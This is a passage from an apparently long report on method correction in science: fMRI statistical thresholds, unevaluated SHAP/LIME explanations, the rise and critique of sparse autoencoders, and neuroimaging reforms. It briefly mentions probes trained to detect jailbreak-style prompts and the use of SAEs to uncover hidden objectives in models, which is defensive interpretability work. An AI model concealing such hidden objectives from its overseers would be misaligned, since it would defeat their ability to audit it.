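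Most of these researchers weren't using the citation to justify a looser threshold. The two most common choices in the last row, p < 0.001 with at least 10 voxels and p < 0.001 with at least 50, are both stricter for each voxel than the original recommendation. But such thresholds may still be far too lenient. As noted earlier, p < 0.001 with a minimum of ten small voxels produced false clusters in most of Eklund and colleagues' analyses with nearly every tool.

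The 2009 recommendation came from a simulation with a particular voxel size and amount of blurring, both of which affect how large chance clusters grow. Yeung checked the 108 papers that used one of the uncorrected thresholds. Only two had about the same voxel size as the simulation, 26 had the same amount of blurring, and none matched the simulation on threshold, voxel size and blurring together. Some researchers cited the article for other techniques, such as scalp recordings of electrical activity, which the simulation hadn't covered.

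Lieberman and Cunningham tolerated false positives because they expected later studies and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, to weed them out, whereas a meta-analysis can't include an effect that nobody reports. Yeung replies that false positives can also steer later research, because researchers often use earlier results to choose which regions to examine. He cites a survey in which only 30% of meta-analyses of a common type included the recommended minimum of 17 experiments. With fewer experiments, a single false result can have a lot of influence on the combined result.

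Yeung selected papers because they cited the 2009 article, so his sample shows how people use that article but can't show how common uncorrected thresholds are. By his own earlier count, uncorrected results were already rare in 2017. The 2009 article had 1,013 citations by September 2023, but that number is a very misleading measure of support for its recommended threshold.

### Explanation tools in applied work

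People who use AI in medicine, finance or engineering often want to explain their network's predictions, and they usually use a ready-made tool from a software library. Two of the most popular are LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one prediction, and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. Both score the inputs, much as a saliency map scores pixels.

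Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied such tools to a practical problem and described the result as explainable or interpretable. In 152 of the papers (81%), the researchers hadn't evaluated the explanations in any way, even with a case study.

| Tool | Papers | Papers without any evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 102 | 92 (90%) |
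| LIME | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| A combination of tools | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| A new method | 49 | 33 (67%) |

Researchers who took SHAP from a library were less likely to evaluate it than researchers who proposed their own methods were to evaluate theirs. They may have assumed that SHAP's developers had already checked it. But a method that explains one network well on one kind of data may not work for another, so an earlier evaluation can't replace a new one. Citing a threshold worked out for scans with a different voxel size is a similar mistake.

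The 81% applies only to papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME and that Mainali and Weber could read for free. One person did the manual review. The review examined what the researchers had checked, not whether their explanations were right, so a paper without an evaluation may still contain good explanations.

Mainali and Weber think easy-to-use libraries help explain why SHAP and LIME are so popular. By May 2023, the papers that introduced SHAP and LIME had 12,740 and 12,504 citations on Google Scholar. A paper on influence functions, which trace a prediction back to examples in the training data, had 2,193. But these counts include papers that criticise the tools, and they don't show how many people would have chosen differently if another tool had been just as easy to install.

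A default can also affect the explanation itself. Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that is the same in the input image and the starting image. If a library's default starting image is black, every black pixel gets zero, even if the network relies on it. A user who never changes the default could conclude that a dark tumour on a scan didn't matter to the network.

None of these figures shows whether researchers changed their choice of saliency method after Adebayo and colleagues published their null tests in 2018. Citation counts for Guided BackProp wouldn't settle it, because people also cite the method to criticise it. A survey like Woo and colleagues', sampling papers from before and after 2018, would be more informative. It would record which method and settings each paper used, whether the researchers had changed the library's defaults, and whether they had run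 the method on a randomized network.

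## Sparse autoencoders and their critics, 2023 to 2026

Many researchers adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after October 2023, but by March 2025 one of the laboratories that had built them had lowered their priority. Dated public documents record most of what happened in between, so SAEs are a convenient case for measuring how quickly interpretability researchers correct their own methods.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

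Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in its activations instead of a neuron of its own. The aim of an SAE is to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation in two steps:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the activation and z is a much longer list of feature strengths. The function f sets most of these strengths to zero. Each feature has a direction, stored in W₂. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b₂. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used activations of 2,304 numbers and a list of 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

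Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty of λ for each active feature. If λ is 0.1, activating a feature lowers the total only when it reduces the squared error by more than 0.1. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than neurons could copy every activation perfectly and reveal nothing. The number of active features changes in jumps, which makes it awkward to optimise, so many early SAEs penalised the total strength of the features instead. A later version, TopK, keeps only the k strongest features.

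This formula has no term for meaning or for what the network does with the activation afterwards. The labels come later, usually from another language model. Korznikov and colleagues gave a model up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and asked it for a short description. A second model then read the description and guessed which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

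### Why SAEs spread

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted more than 4,000 features from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. Some were easy to name, such as those for DNA sequences and legal terms. The researchers' employer, Anthropic, put the features online for anyone to browse. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) reported similar success.

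SAEs soon became easy to use. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, opened to researchers in March 2024. In April, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) listed the DeepMind team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. Anthropic published features from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in May, and OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so researchers studying those models no longer had to train their own.

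Readable features, public demonstrations and free software arrived almost together, so it's hard to tell which mattered most. Developers also released new versions quickly, eight between October 2023 and December 2024 by one count. They mostly judged these by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. That is a convenient target, but accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the network uses those features.

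### Interpretable features in random networks

Bricken and colleagues had run a null test of their own in 2023. Label scores clearly distinguished their trained one-layer network from a random one. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the same comparison on much larger networks, language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

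- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same random model, but with the trained word vectors
- a control that received a new random vector every time a word appeared

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a language model label them, and measured how well the same language model could use a label to tell correctly highlighted words from incorrectly highlighted ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, which agrees with the 2023 null test. That test's result was correct for a small network but didn't carry over to larger ones.

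The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, features tended to respond to one word or a few, and they didn't become more complex with depth. A feature for the word "serendipitous" is easy to label and score, so a high average score isn't evidence that the features are learned concepts rather than individual words.

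The paper's first title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title faults the scores rather than the SAEs, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues state that SAEs may well capture things in trained models that random models lack.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

An SAE that passes a null test might still be no more useful than a simpler method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared this approach with five standard methods, including logistic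 regression, trained directly on the model's activations.

Testing many methods and reporting the best result would have been another form of double dipping, so the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAEs also gave no overall advantage with few examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, they did worse than logistic regression when training data was mislabelled, and often when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

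A good label for a feature can still mislead. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.64 on French sentences because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones, and Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this. Their SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks when they used only the last word of each text, and on 19.6% when they used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last word. When those could also use the whole text, SAE probes won on 8.7% of tasks. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a better baseline, although they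 had wanted SAEs to win.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and also steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations. They drew 500 concepts for each test from the labels of Gemma Scope features. One of the simplest rivals was the difference in means:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, based on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one poor rating lowered it sharply.

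| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

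A linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than an SAE, so detecting a concept and controlling it are different tasks. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature closed about nine tenths of the gap to the best detector, so much of the SAEs' poor detection came from bad feature labels, as *AxBench* acknowledges. But counting words detected concepts about as well as the better-chosen features did, and choosing better features didn't improve steering.

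### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The training prompts included some known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and the test prompts included different ones. They hoped that a probe using only a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns and so would work better on new tricks.

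An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The team wondered whether the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, but training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE was discarding relevant information.

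SAEs did help in one way, by leading the team to accidental differences in the data, such as prompts from one source ending in brackets. Smith and colleagues point out that removing these differences made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since a linear probe might otherwise have relied on them and failed on the new prompts.

The DeepMind team stopped treating basic SAE research as a priority and turned to other interpretability projects, but it kept SAEs for exploring and debugging. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) first described this as DeepMind deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability", a much larger claim, though the article was more precise later on. As with the 40,000 fMRI studies, people briefly treated a result about one method as a judgement on a whole field.

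These negative results are not fully independent, because two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-authored the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. But they had helped build Gemma Scope, so they had little reason to want SAEs to fail.

### What defenders replied

One reply, from Heap and colleagues themselves, is that the features in random networks may be real structure in the text that the random layers passed along, as can happen with probes. If a word vector is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives another such sum, and an SAE could recover its parts.

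Heap and colleagues tested this by running artificial data and real word vectors through a small random network. The network preserved sparse structure, but it also seemed to create some, even from random noise. They left open which effect explains the results for language models, and Biderman and colleagues list the question among the field's open problems. Work on chess gives some indirect support to the preservation explanation. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike words, don't necessarily correspond to anything sparse in the input.

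If the reply is correct, it supports the SAE's description of the text, but not the claim that the features show what the network learned.

Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to look for hidden objectives in models, raised a different objection in an online exchange with the DeepMind team. He argued that probing was a poor test because even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce probes that work better on new data. Another commenter argued that someone with labelled examples of harmful prompts can simply train a linear probe, and that SAEs are attractive because they might find concepts nobody has specified. A member of the DeepMind team also thought that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery, but that such a large gap on an important task still counted against them. Marks considered discovery less important, and put only about 35% of the expected value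 of interpretability in finding unexpected problems. He saw more value in overseeing how a model reaches its answers when no available data isolates that process.

The evidence on discovery is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through an SAE feature that many labels in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were wrong. Another feature, which responded to full stops, led them to notice that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing were more likely to end in a full stop. They later found that logistic regression could reveal both flaws. This is a real test of whether SAEs help with discovery, but it favours logistic regression, because it's easier to find a problem after someone has pointed it out. A fairer test would give the same faulty datasets to separate groups with different tools.

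Marks reported a similar result from an exercise in which teams had to work out a model's hidden objective. Searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a strong alternative to SAEs, which had seemed to be the best approach. He also defended using SAEs to remove gender-related features from a classifier that predicts people's professions, without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words also worked well for this task. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expected SAEs to help where no such shortcut exists, a prediction that has to be tested on harder tasks.

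Others hoped to get better results from improved sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight versions and found that newer ones were slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues were more hopeful about one of them, Matryoshka, which reduced some known distortions in the features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, challenged the steering result. They labelled features by matching them to tags people had added to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With these labels, SAEs came close to the published score for LoRA on *AxBench* but still scored below prompting.

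This usefully corrects the claim that SAE features steer badly, but it covers only selected features. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that scored low on a measure of steering ability, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas *AxBench* used 500 concepts sampled from a list. The result shows that some features steer well and that people can find them with labelled data, but not that a typical feature steers well. Needing labelled data also makes SAEs less attractive, since they were supposed to find concepts without it.

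### Null tests for the autoencoder itself

Heap and colleagues randomized the network, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, they froze every feature's direction at random and trained only the SAE's other parameters. In another, they froze at random the weights that largely determine when a feature activates. In the third, they let the directions change during training, but only within a set distance of their random starting points.

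This third, partly restricted version nearly matched ordinary SAEs on label scores (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). It also matched them at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), for example making a model place Paris in Japan while still treating its residents as French speakers.

This restriction is fairly loose, however. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical. That still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so these SAEs had plenty of room to learn. The stricter versions did worse on several measures. With one type of SAE, freezing the directions entirely lowered the share of variation the reconstruction explained from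 0.85 to 0.58. With another, editing scores fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. Detection scores barely fell. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance, which is the multiple comparisons problem again.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, so that they could check which ones an SAE recovered. Three of the four types they tested, including Matryoshka, explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK, the fourth, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type found 3 of the 3,200. Real activations may be harder or easier than these, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

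There may also be no single correct list of features. Biderman and colleagues note that SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) broke a feature for "Einstein" down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task, which is the pragmatic position described earlier.

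### How fast was the correction?

The answer depends on when the clock starts. These intervals are in calendar months:

| Starting point | To the test by Heap and colleagues (January 2025) | To DeepMind's announcement (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, October 2023 | 15 | 17 |
| DeepMind makes SAEs its main goal, April 2024 | 9 | 11 |
| Release of Gemma Scope, August 2024 | 5 | 7 |

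Bricken and colleagues included a null test in the 2023 paper that made SAEs popular, so there was no delay if any null test counts. The first column measures the time until someone repeated that test on networks of a more realistic size. Null tests of the SAE's own parts did not appear until February 2026, 28 months after the 2023 paper.

Even the longest of these intervals is much shorter than the 15 years that AFNI's bug went unnoticed. Interpretability researchers had some practical advantages. They could make a random network with almost no effort and download the trained SAEs for free, and some of the people who built the tool were also testing it.

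But the dates don't show that the null test changed anyone's mind. Smith and colleagues mainly cited comparisons in which SAEs failed to beat simpler methods. Some of these comparisons were their own, and they must have started that work before the January papers came out. A blog post by agarriga, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, does list the random-network result among the reasons for growing discontent. It also reports that Lee Sharkey, a co-author of one of the earliest SAE papers, moved his group to a different method for theoretical reasons.

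DeepMind's announcement is also evidence about only one team's priorities. Researchers kept working on SAEs through 2026, and the papers that examined them most closely used somewhat better controls. Jørgensen and Hansen, for instance, compared SAEs with prompting on the same concepts and held out one layer of the model and several Stack Exchange sites while tuning their method. In October 2026, *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a testbed for interpretability methods, still cited several SAE papers, though citations are weak evidence of whether people use SAEs or how they check them.

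SAEs were also the most popular tool in the field when these tests appeared, so many researchers had a reason to examine them. A less popular method could go much longer before anyone tests it on a network with random weights.

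## Which reforms changed practice in neuroimaging

Less popular methods might not attract such scrutiny, so from about 2008 brain imaging researchers also tried to improve practice across the field with journal rules, reporting guidelines, shared software and analysis plans written in advance.

We can judge a reform by whether researchers adopt it, whether it changes their behaviour, and whether it makes their findings more reliable. In preregistration, for example, researchers file a study plan before they see the data. A laboratory has adopted the reform if it files a plan, and has changed its behaviour if it keeps to the plan when the result is disappointing. Its findings have become more reliable if other teams can repeat more of them than before.

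Most of the evidence on these reforms is about adoption, and some is about behaviour. Evidence about reliability is scarce, partly because it is expensive to collect. If a reform raised the share of studies that replicate from 40% to 60%, researchers would have to repeat about 97 studies from before the reform and 97 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Each repeat would need new volunteers and scanner time.

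### Refusing uncorrected results

Roiser, Linden and colleagues (2016) announced in *Minimum statistical standards for submissions to Neuroimage* that the journal NeuroImage: Clinical would normally return a paper without review if it drew conclusions from uncorrected results. The journal would also refuse papers that relied on a fixed rule such as p < 0.005 in ten voxels. It ruled out one form of double dipping, in which researchers find a peak, draw a region around it and correct only for the tests inside that region. It allowed rare exceptions, such as exploratory studies of unusual patient groups.

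The journal was less strict about cluster tests. It only encouraged researchers to use a stricter cluster-defining threshold, unless they used a permutation test.

Four surveys give an idea of how common uncorrected results were before and after this rule:

| Papers from | How the survey chose them | Papers without a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2012 | 241 from a random sample of a PubMed search | 41% |
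| 2010–2011 | 100 clinical studies in six leading journals | 19% |
| 2010–2011 | 814 in seven leading journals, found with the words "fMRI" and "threshold" | 6% |
| 2017 | 388 task studies from a PubMed search, in 125 journals | 4.4% |

The choice of papers greatly affects these figures. Woo and colleagues, who found the 6%, looked only at leading journals, and a paper that mentions thresholds may be more careful about statistics than one that doesn't. The fairest comparison is between Joshua Carp's 41% and the 4.4% in Andy Yeung's *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, because both come from broad PubMed searches. However, Yeung left out several kinds of study and recorded the strictest threshold that each paper used for its main analyses, so although a large fall seems real, it may be smaller than the two figures suggest.

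The rule at NeuroImage: Clinical can't be the main cause. Yeung collected his papers less than a year after the announcement, and only eight of the 388 came from that journal. The journal was also mostly enforcing a norm its reviewers already held. Roiser and colleagues wrote that submissions rarely relied on uncorrected tests of single voxels, and that reviewers invariably disliked papers that fell short of the new standards.

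The cluster-defining threshold hardly changed. In Yeung's sample, 142 of the 270 studies with cluster tests (53%) used a threshold looser than 0.001 or didn't state one. He describes this as a fall from about 61% in Woo and colleagues' survey. That small improvement is doubtful, because the earlier survey's counts, which Nichols published on the NISOx blog, also give about 53%.

### Why one habit changed and the other didn't

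A reviewer can spot a missing correction in seconds, and the researcher can usually add one by rerunning the last step of the analysis. A loose cluster-defining threshold is harder to notice because the paper still reports a corrected p-value below 0.05 and the threshold is the software's default. Journals also gave conflicting advice. In 2016, an editorial in another imaging journal suggested that studies not trying to identify precise locations might consider more liberal thresholds.

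Psychology offers some support for this explanation. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* found that only 24% of articles with p-values reported a correction for multiple tests, although most ran several tests. The figure was 50% in Behavioral Neuroscience and about 2% in the Journal of Management. Ten tests in a table look more normal to a reviewer than 50,000 tests on a brain map. However, the search was automated, and some of the articles may not have needed a correction.

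Statcheck is a program that recalculates p-values from the other numbers in a paper. In 2024, Michèle Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts made a partly controlled comparison of two psychology journals that had started using it during peer review and two similar journals that hadn't. Inconsistent p-values, which are easy to detect and fix, declined much more steeply in the journals that used it.

Technical advice can change practice without a journal rule. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* tracked a common type of imaging meta-analysis over ten years. In the early 2010s, more than 80% of these papers each year controlled the false discovery rate voxel by voxel. Simon Eickhoff and colleagues advised against this method in 2016, and cluster tests then largely replaced it. Eickhoff had helped develop this type of meta-analysis, and its standard software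 offered both corrections, so users could follow his advice by choosing a different option. The timing suggests that the advice caused the change but doesn't prove it.

### New defaults and standard pipelines

If researchers mostly keep the default, changing it should be an effective reform. According to Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump, Is the Science of fMRI Learning from Its Mistakes?*, developers were updating their packages soon after *Cluster failure* came out. FSL's developers later raised its default cluster-defining threshold from z = 2.3 to z = 3.1 (roughly from p < 0.01 to p < 0.001). The change came too late to affect most of the papers in Yeung's survey. Repeating the survey on recent papers would show whether FSL users adopted the new default.

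Another approach is to standardise the steps before the statistical test. A free program called fMRIPrep corrects for head movement, aligns each brain with a template and produces images for checking every step. It also writes a description of what it did, including exact software versions, for researchers to paste into their papers. It runs in a container, which packages the program with everything it needs, so it behaves the same way on different computers.

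*Open Science Practices in Neuroimaging* (2021) surveyed researchers by email, finding them through a PubMed search for human fMRI studies. Of the 183 participants, 66% had used containerised programs of this kind and 44% had used fMRIPrep, according to *Reproducible brain PET data analysis* (Naseri, Ramakrishnapillai and Carmichael, 2024). People who like such tools were probably more likely to answer, so the true figures may be lower, but this is still wide adoption for software that first appeared in the late 2010s.

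Using one pipeline removes some of the freedom to try several and report the best result, but it doesn't show that the pipeline is right. In 2024, Xinhui Li and colleagues ran the same scans through five independently developed pipelines and found only moderate agreement between the results. If everyone used the same one, the disagreement would disappear from the literature, but any error in that pipeline would affect every study. fMRIPrep also leaves the cluster-defining threshold to the user, so it can't prevent a bad choice of threshold.

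### Reporting guidelines

In 2016, a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping published guidelines known as COBIDAS, which list more than 100 things to report about an imaging study. Complete reporting lets readers see which method the researchers used and check whether it has a known flaw, though it doesn't make the analysis correct.

Papers often left out information that the earlier guidelines, from 2008, recommended reporting. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* checked 100 papers from 2010 and 2011 against 83 items based on those guidelines. The median paper reported 51% of the items, and the best reported 78%. No paper gave the size of an effect that wasn't significant. Guo, Parlar and colleagues, who did the review, thought the guidelines were too long for journals with strict word limits and suggested a shorter list,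 but COBIDAS was even longer than the 2008 guidelines.

Naseri and colleagues cite a review of 160 fMRI papers as evidence that most researchers have adopted the COBIDAS recommendations. In that review, 85% of papers clearly described the study design, 80% the alignment to a template and 77% the correction for head movement. But the papers came from 2004 to 2019, so most appeared before COBIDAS existed. The figures show that researchers commonly report these basic steps, but provide little evidence about whether the guidelines made a difference.

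Following every COBIDAS recommendation can be a lot of work. *Age-preserved semantic memory and the CRUNCH effect manifested as differential semantic control*, a registered report on ageing and memory for word meanings, followed the guidelines as far as possible, but reports that full adherence would have required extensive extra procedures, such as collecting participants' IQ. Volunteers have been turning the guidelines into a checklist that is easier to use, *A checklist for methods and results reporting for neuroimaging studies*, but describe it as very much a work in progress.

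Specialists have also kept producing new lists. *Quality and denoising in real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* reviewed 128 studies in which people tried to control their own brain activity. It concluded that many had probably left out processing steps, and it proposed a reporting template in addition to two existing checklists. In *Evaluating the methodological quality of coordinate-based meta-analyses*, Fusar-Poli (2026) introduced another checklist for researchers to submit with imaging meta-analyses, eight years after specialists published "Ten Simple Rules" for the same purpose.

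The best evidence on checklists comes from animal research. In 2019, Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues reported a randomized trial of about 1,700 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. The journal asked half of the authors to complete a checklist based on ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for reporting animal experiments. No paper in either group complied fully. The only clear improvement was in the share of papers that described how the animals were kept, which rose from 52% to 74%.

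Stricter enforcement seems to work somewhat better. In 2013, the Nature journals introduced a mandatory checklist for life science papers. A later evaluation checked whether animal studies reported four basic safeguards, including randomization and blinding. In the Nature journals, the share reporting all four rose from 0% to about 16%, while it stayed below 1% in similar papers from other publishers. The comparison wasn't randomized, and 16% is still low. For imaging, a few items that editors insist on seem likely to achieve more than a long list that nobody checks.

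### Shared formats and repositories

Sharing neuroimaging data used to take a lot of manual work. At OpenfMRI, an early public archive, a curator had to help each laboratory rearrange its files, and the team could test the result only by running an analysis to see whether it crashed. The brain imaging data structure (BIDS) solved this with a set of rules for naming and organising a study's files, including plain-text files for details such as the timing of the task. A program called a validator checks whether a dataset follows the rules, so researchers can upload it without a curator (Poldrack, Markiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *The past, present, and future of the brain imaging data structure (BIDS)*).

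The developers of BIDS kept the format close to what laboratories already did and accepted that it wouldn't suit every unusual case. They also gave researchers a selfish reason to use it, because fMRIPrep and similar tools run directly on BIDS datasets. Poldrack and colleagues think this almost certainly increased adoption. By June 2023, the archive OpenNeuro, which replaced OpenfMRI, held more than 850 BIDS datasets from over 34,000 people. Poldrack and colleagues estimate that laboratories have converted well over 100,000 datasets to BIDS in total, although this is an extrapolation from the users of one program.

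Sharing data is less common than converting it. In the survey described by Naseri and colleagues, 66% of respondents had shared raw data at some point, but only 54% intended to do so with their next paper. Respondents mentioned consent forms and ethics boards as obstacles. A promise to share on request is a poor substitute for a repository. In 2022, Mirko Gabelica and colleagues requested the data for 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would provide it, and received it for only about 7%.

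NeuroVault, another repository, stores complete statistical maps, which Nichols wanted every study to publish. On the NISOx blog, he called it shameful that imaging researchers had spent 25 years showing only pictures and tables of peaks, while geneticists routinely shared the result for every gene they tested. Complete maps would also help those who defend lenient thresholds. In *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research*, Lieberman and Cunningham relied on later studies to weed out false positives, but this only works if researchers can see where an effect failed to appear, which a table of significant peaks doesn't show.

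The strongest case for sharing may be *Cluster failure* itself, which depended on scans that other laboratories had made public.

### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration makes it easier to tell which analyses researchers planned and which they thought of after seeing the data. In the same survey, 57.6% of the 283 respondents had preregistered an fMRI study at least once. Of those, only 55% were willing to preregister their next study, and 26% were hesitant. The 57.6% includes anyone who had preregistered even one study, so the share of studies that were preregistered is probably much lower.

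A preregistered plan may not change much if it is vague or nobody compares it with the paper. In 2024, Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power calculation, but they reported positive results just as often and found effects of similar size. Preregistration was therefore associated with better planning, but there was no sign that it reduced selective reporting.

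Registered reports go further, because researchers submit the plan to a journal, reviewers can ask for changes, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. This removes much of the incentive to find significant results. Only 14.1% of the survey's respondents had written a registered report.

In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports in psychology. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

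A simple calculation shows which figure is more believable. If half of all tested hypotheses are true, and studies detect a true effect 80% of the time, the expected share of positive results is:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425

That is close to 44%. To reach 96% honestly, researchers would have to be right almost every time and have almost perfect statistical power.

Some of the gap comes from the choice of topic. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and people tend to replicate findings they doubt. But replications explain little of the gap, because only about 50% of results were positive even in registered reports of original research. Researchers may also choose the format when they are unsure what they will find. The gap is good evidence that registered reports get more negative results published. It is weaker evidence that their positive results are more likely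 to be true, though that should follow if there is less selection for positive results.

Registered reports also seem to be of higher quality. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to assess 29 registered reports from psychology and neuroscience and 57 comparable ordinary papers. The registered reports scored better on all 19 criteria, including the rigour of the methods. However, the reviewers could often tell which format they were reading, and careful researchers may be more likely to choose registered reports.

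### Large samples

Few imaging laboratories can scan thousands of people, so consortia do it. The ABCD study, for example, has followed 11,877 American children. Samples in ordinary studies have grown much less. The median sample in Yeung's survey was 33 people in 2017, compared with 28.5 in an automated count of studies from 2015. Only 21 of the 388 papers in Yeung's survey had more than 100 people.

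A consortium has to settle for short scans and a few tasks that suit everyone. In 2022, James Kennedy and colleagues measured how consistently the ABCD tasks distinguish one child's brain activity from another's. In the regions that the tasks usually activate, the average reliability within a session was 0.088, where 1 is perfect. By the formula that Vul and colleagues used, a true correlation of 0.4 between this activity and a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8 would appear as about 0.11. With thousands of children, researchers can detect a correlation that small, but they can't say much about any one child. The tasks may still show reliably which regions are active on average.

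Longer scans are one remedy. In 2025, Leon Ooi and colleagues found that scanning more people and scanning each person for longer both improved predictions of people's traits. When they included the cost of recruiting each person, 30-minute scans were the most economical on average, about 22% cheaper than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy. In 2024, Kaidi Kang and colleagues found that studies of how the brain changes with age replicate better if they include a wider range of ages or scan the same people repeatedly.

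Some researchers can't use a consortium's data because it doesn't include the patients or the task they want to study. In *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*, Klapwijk, van den Bos and colleagues (2020) write that children are hard to recruit and move more in the scanner, and that a study of development needs enough children at each age. They suggest that small laboratories adopt reforms one at a time and collect more data from each person on fewer tasks.

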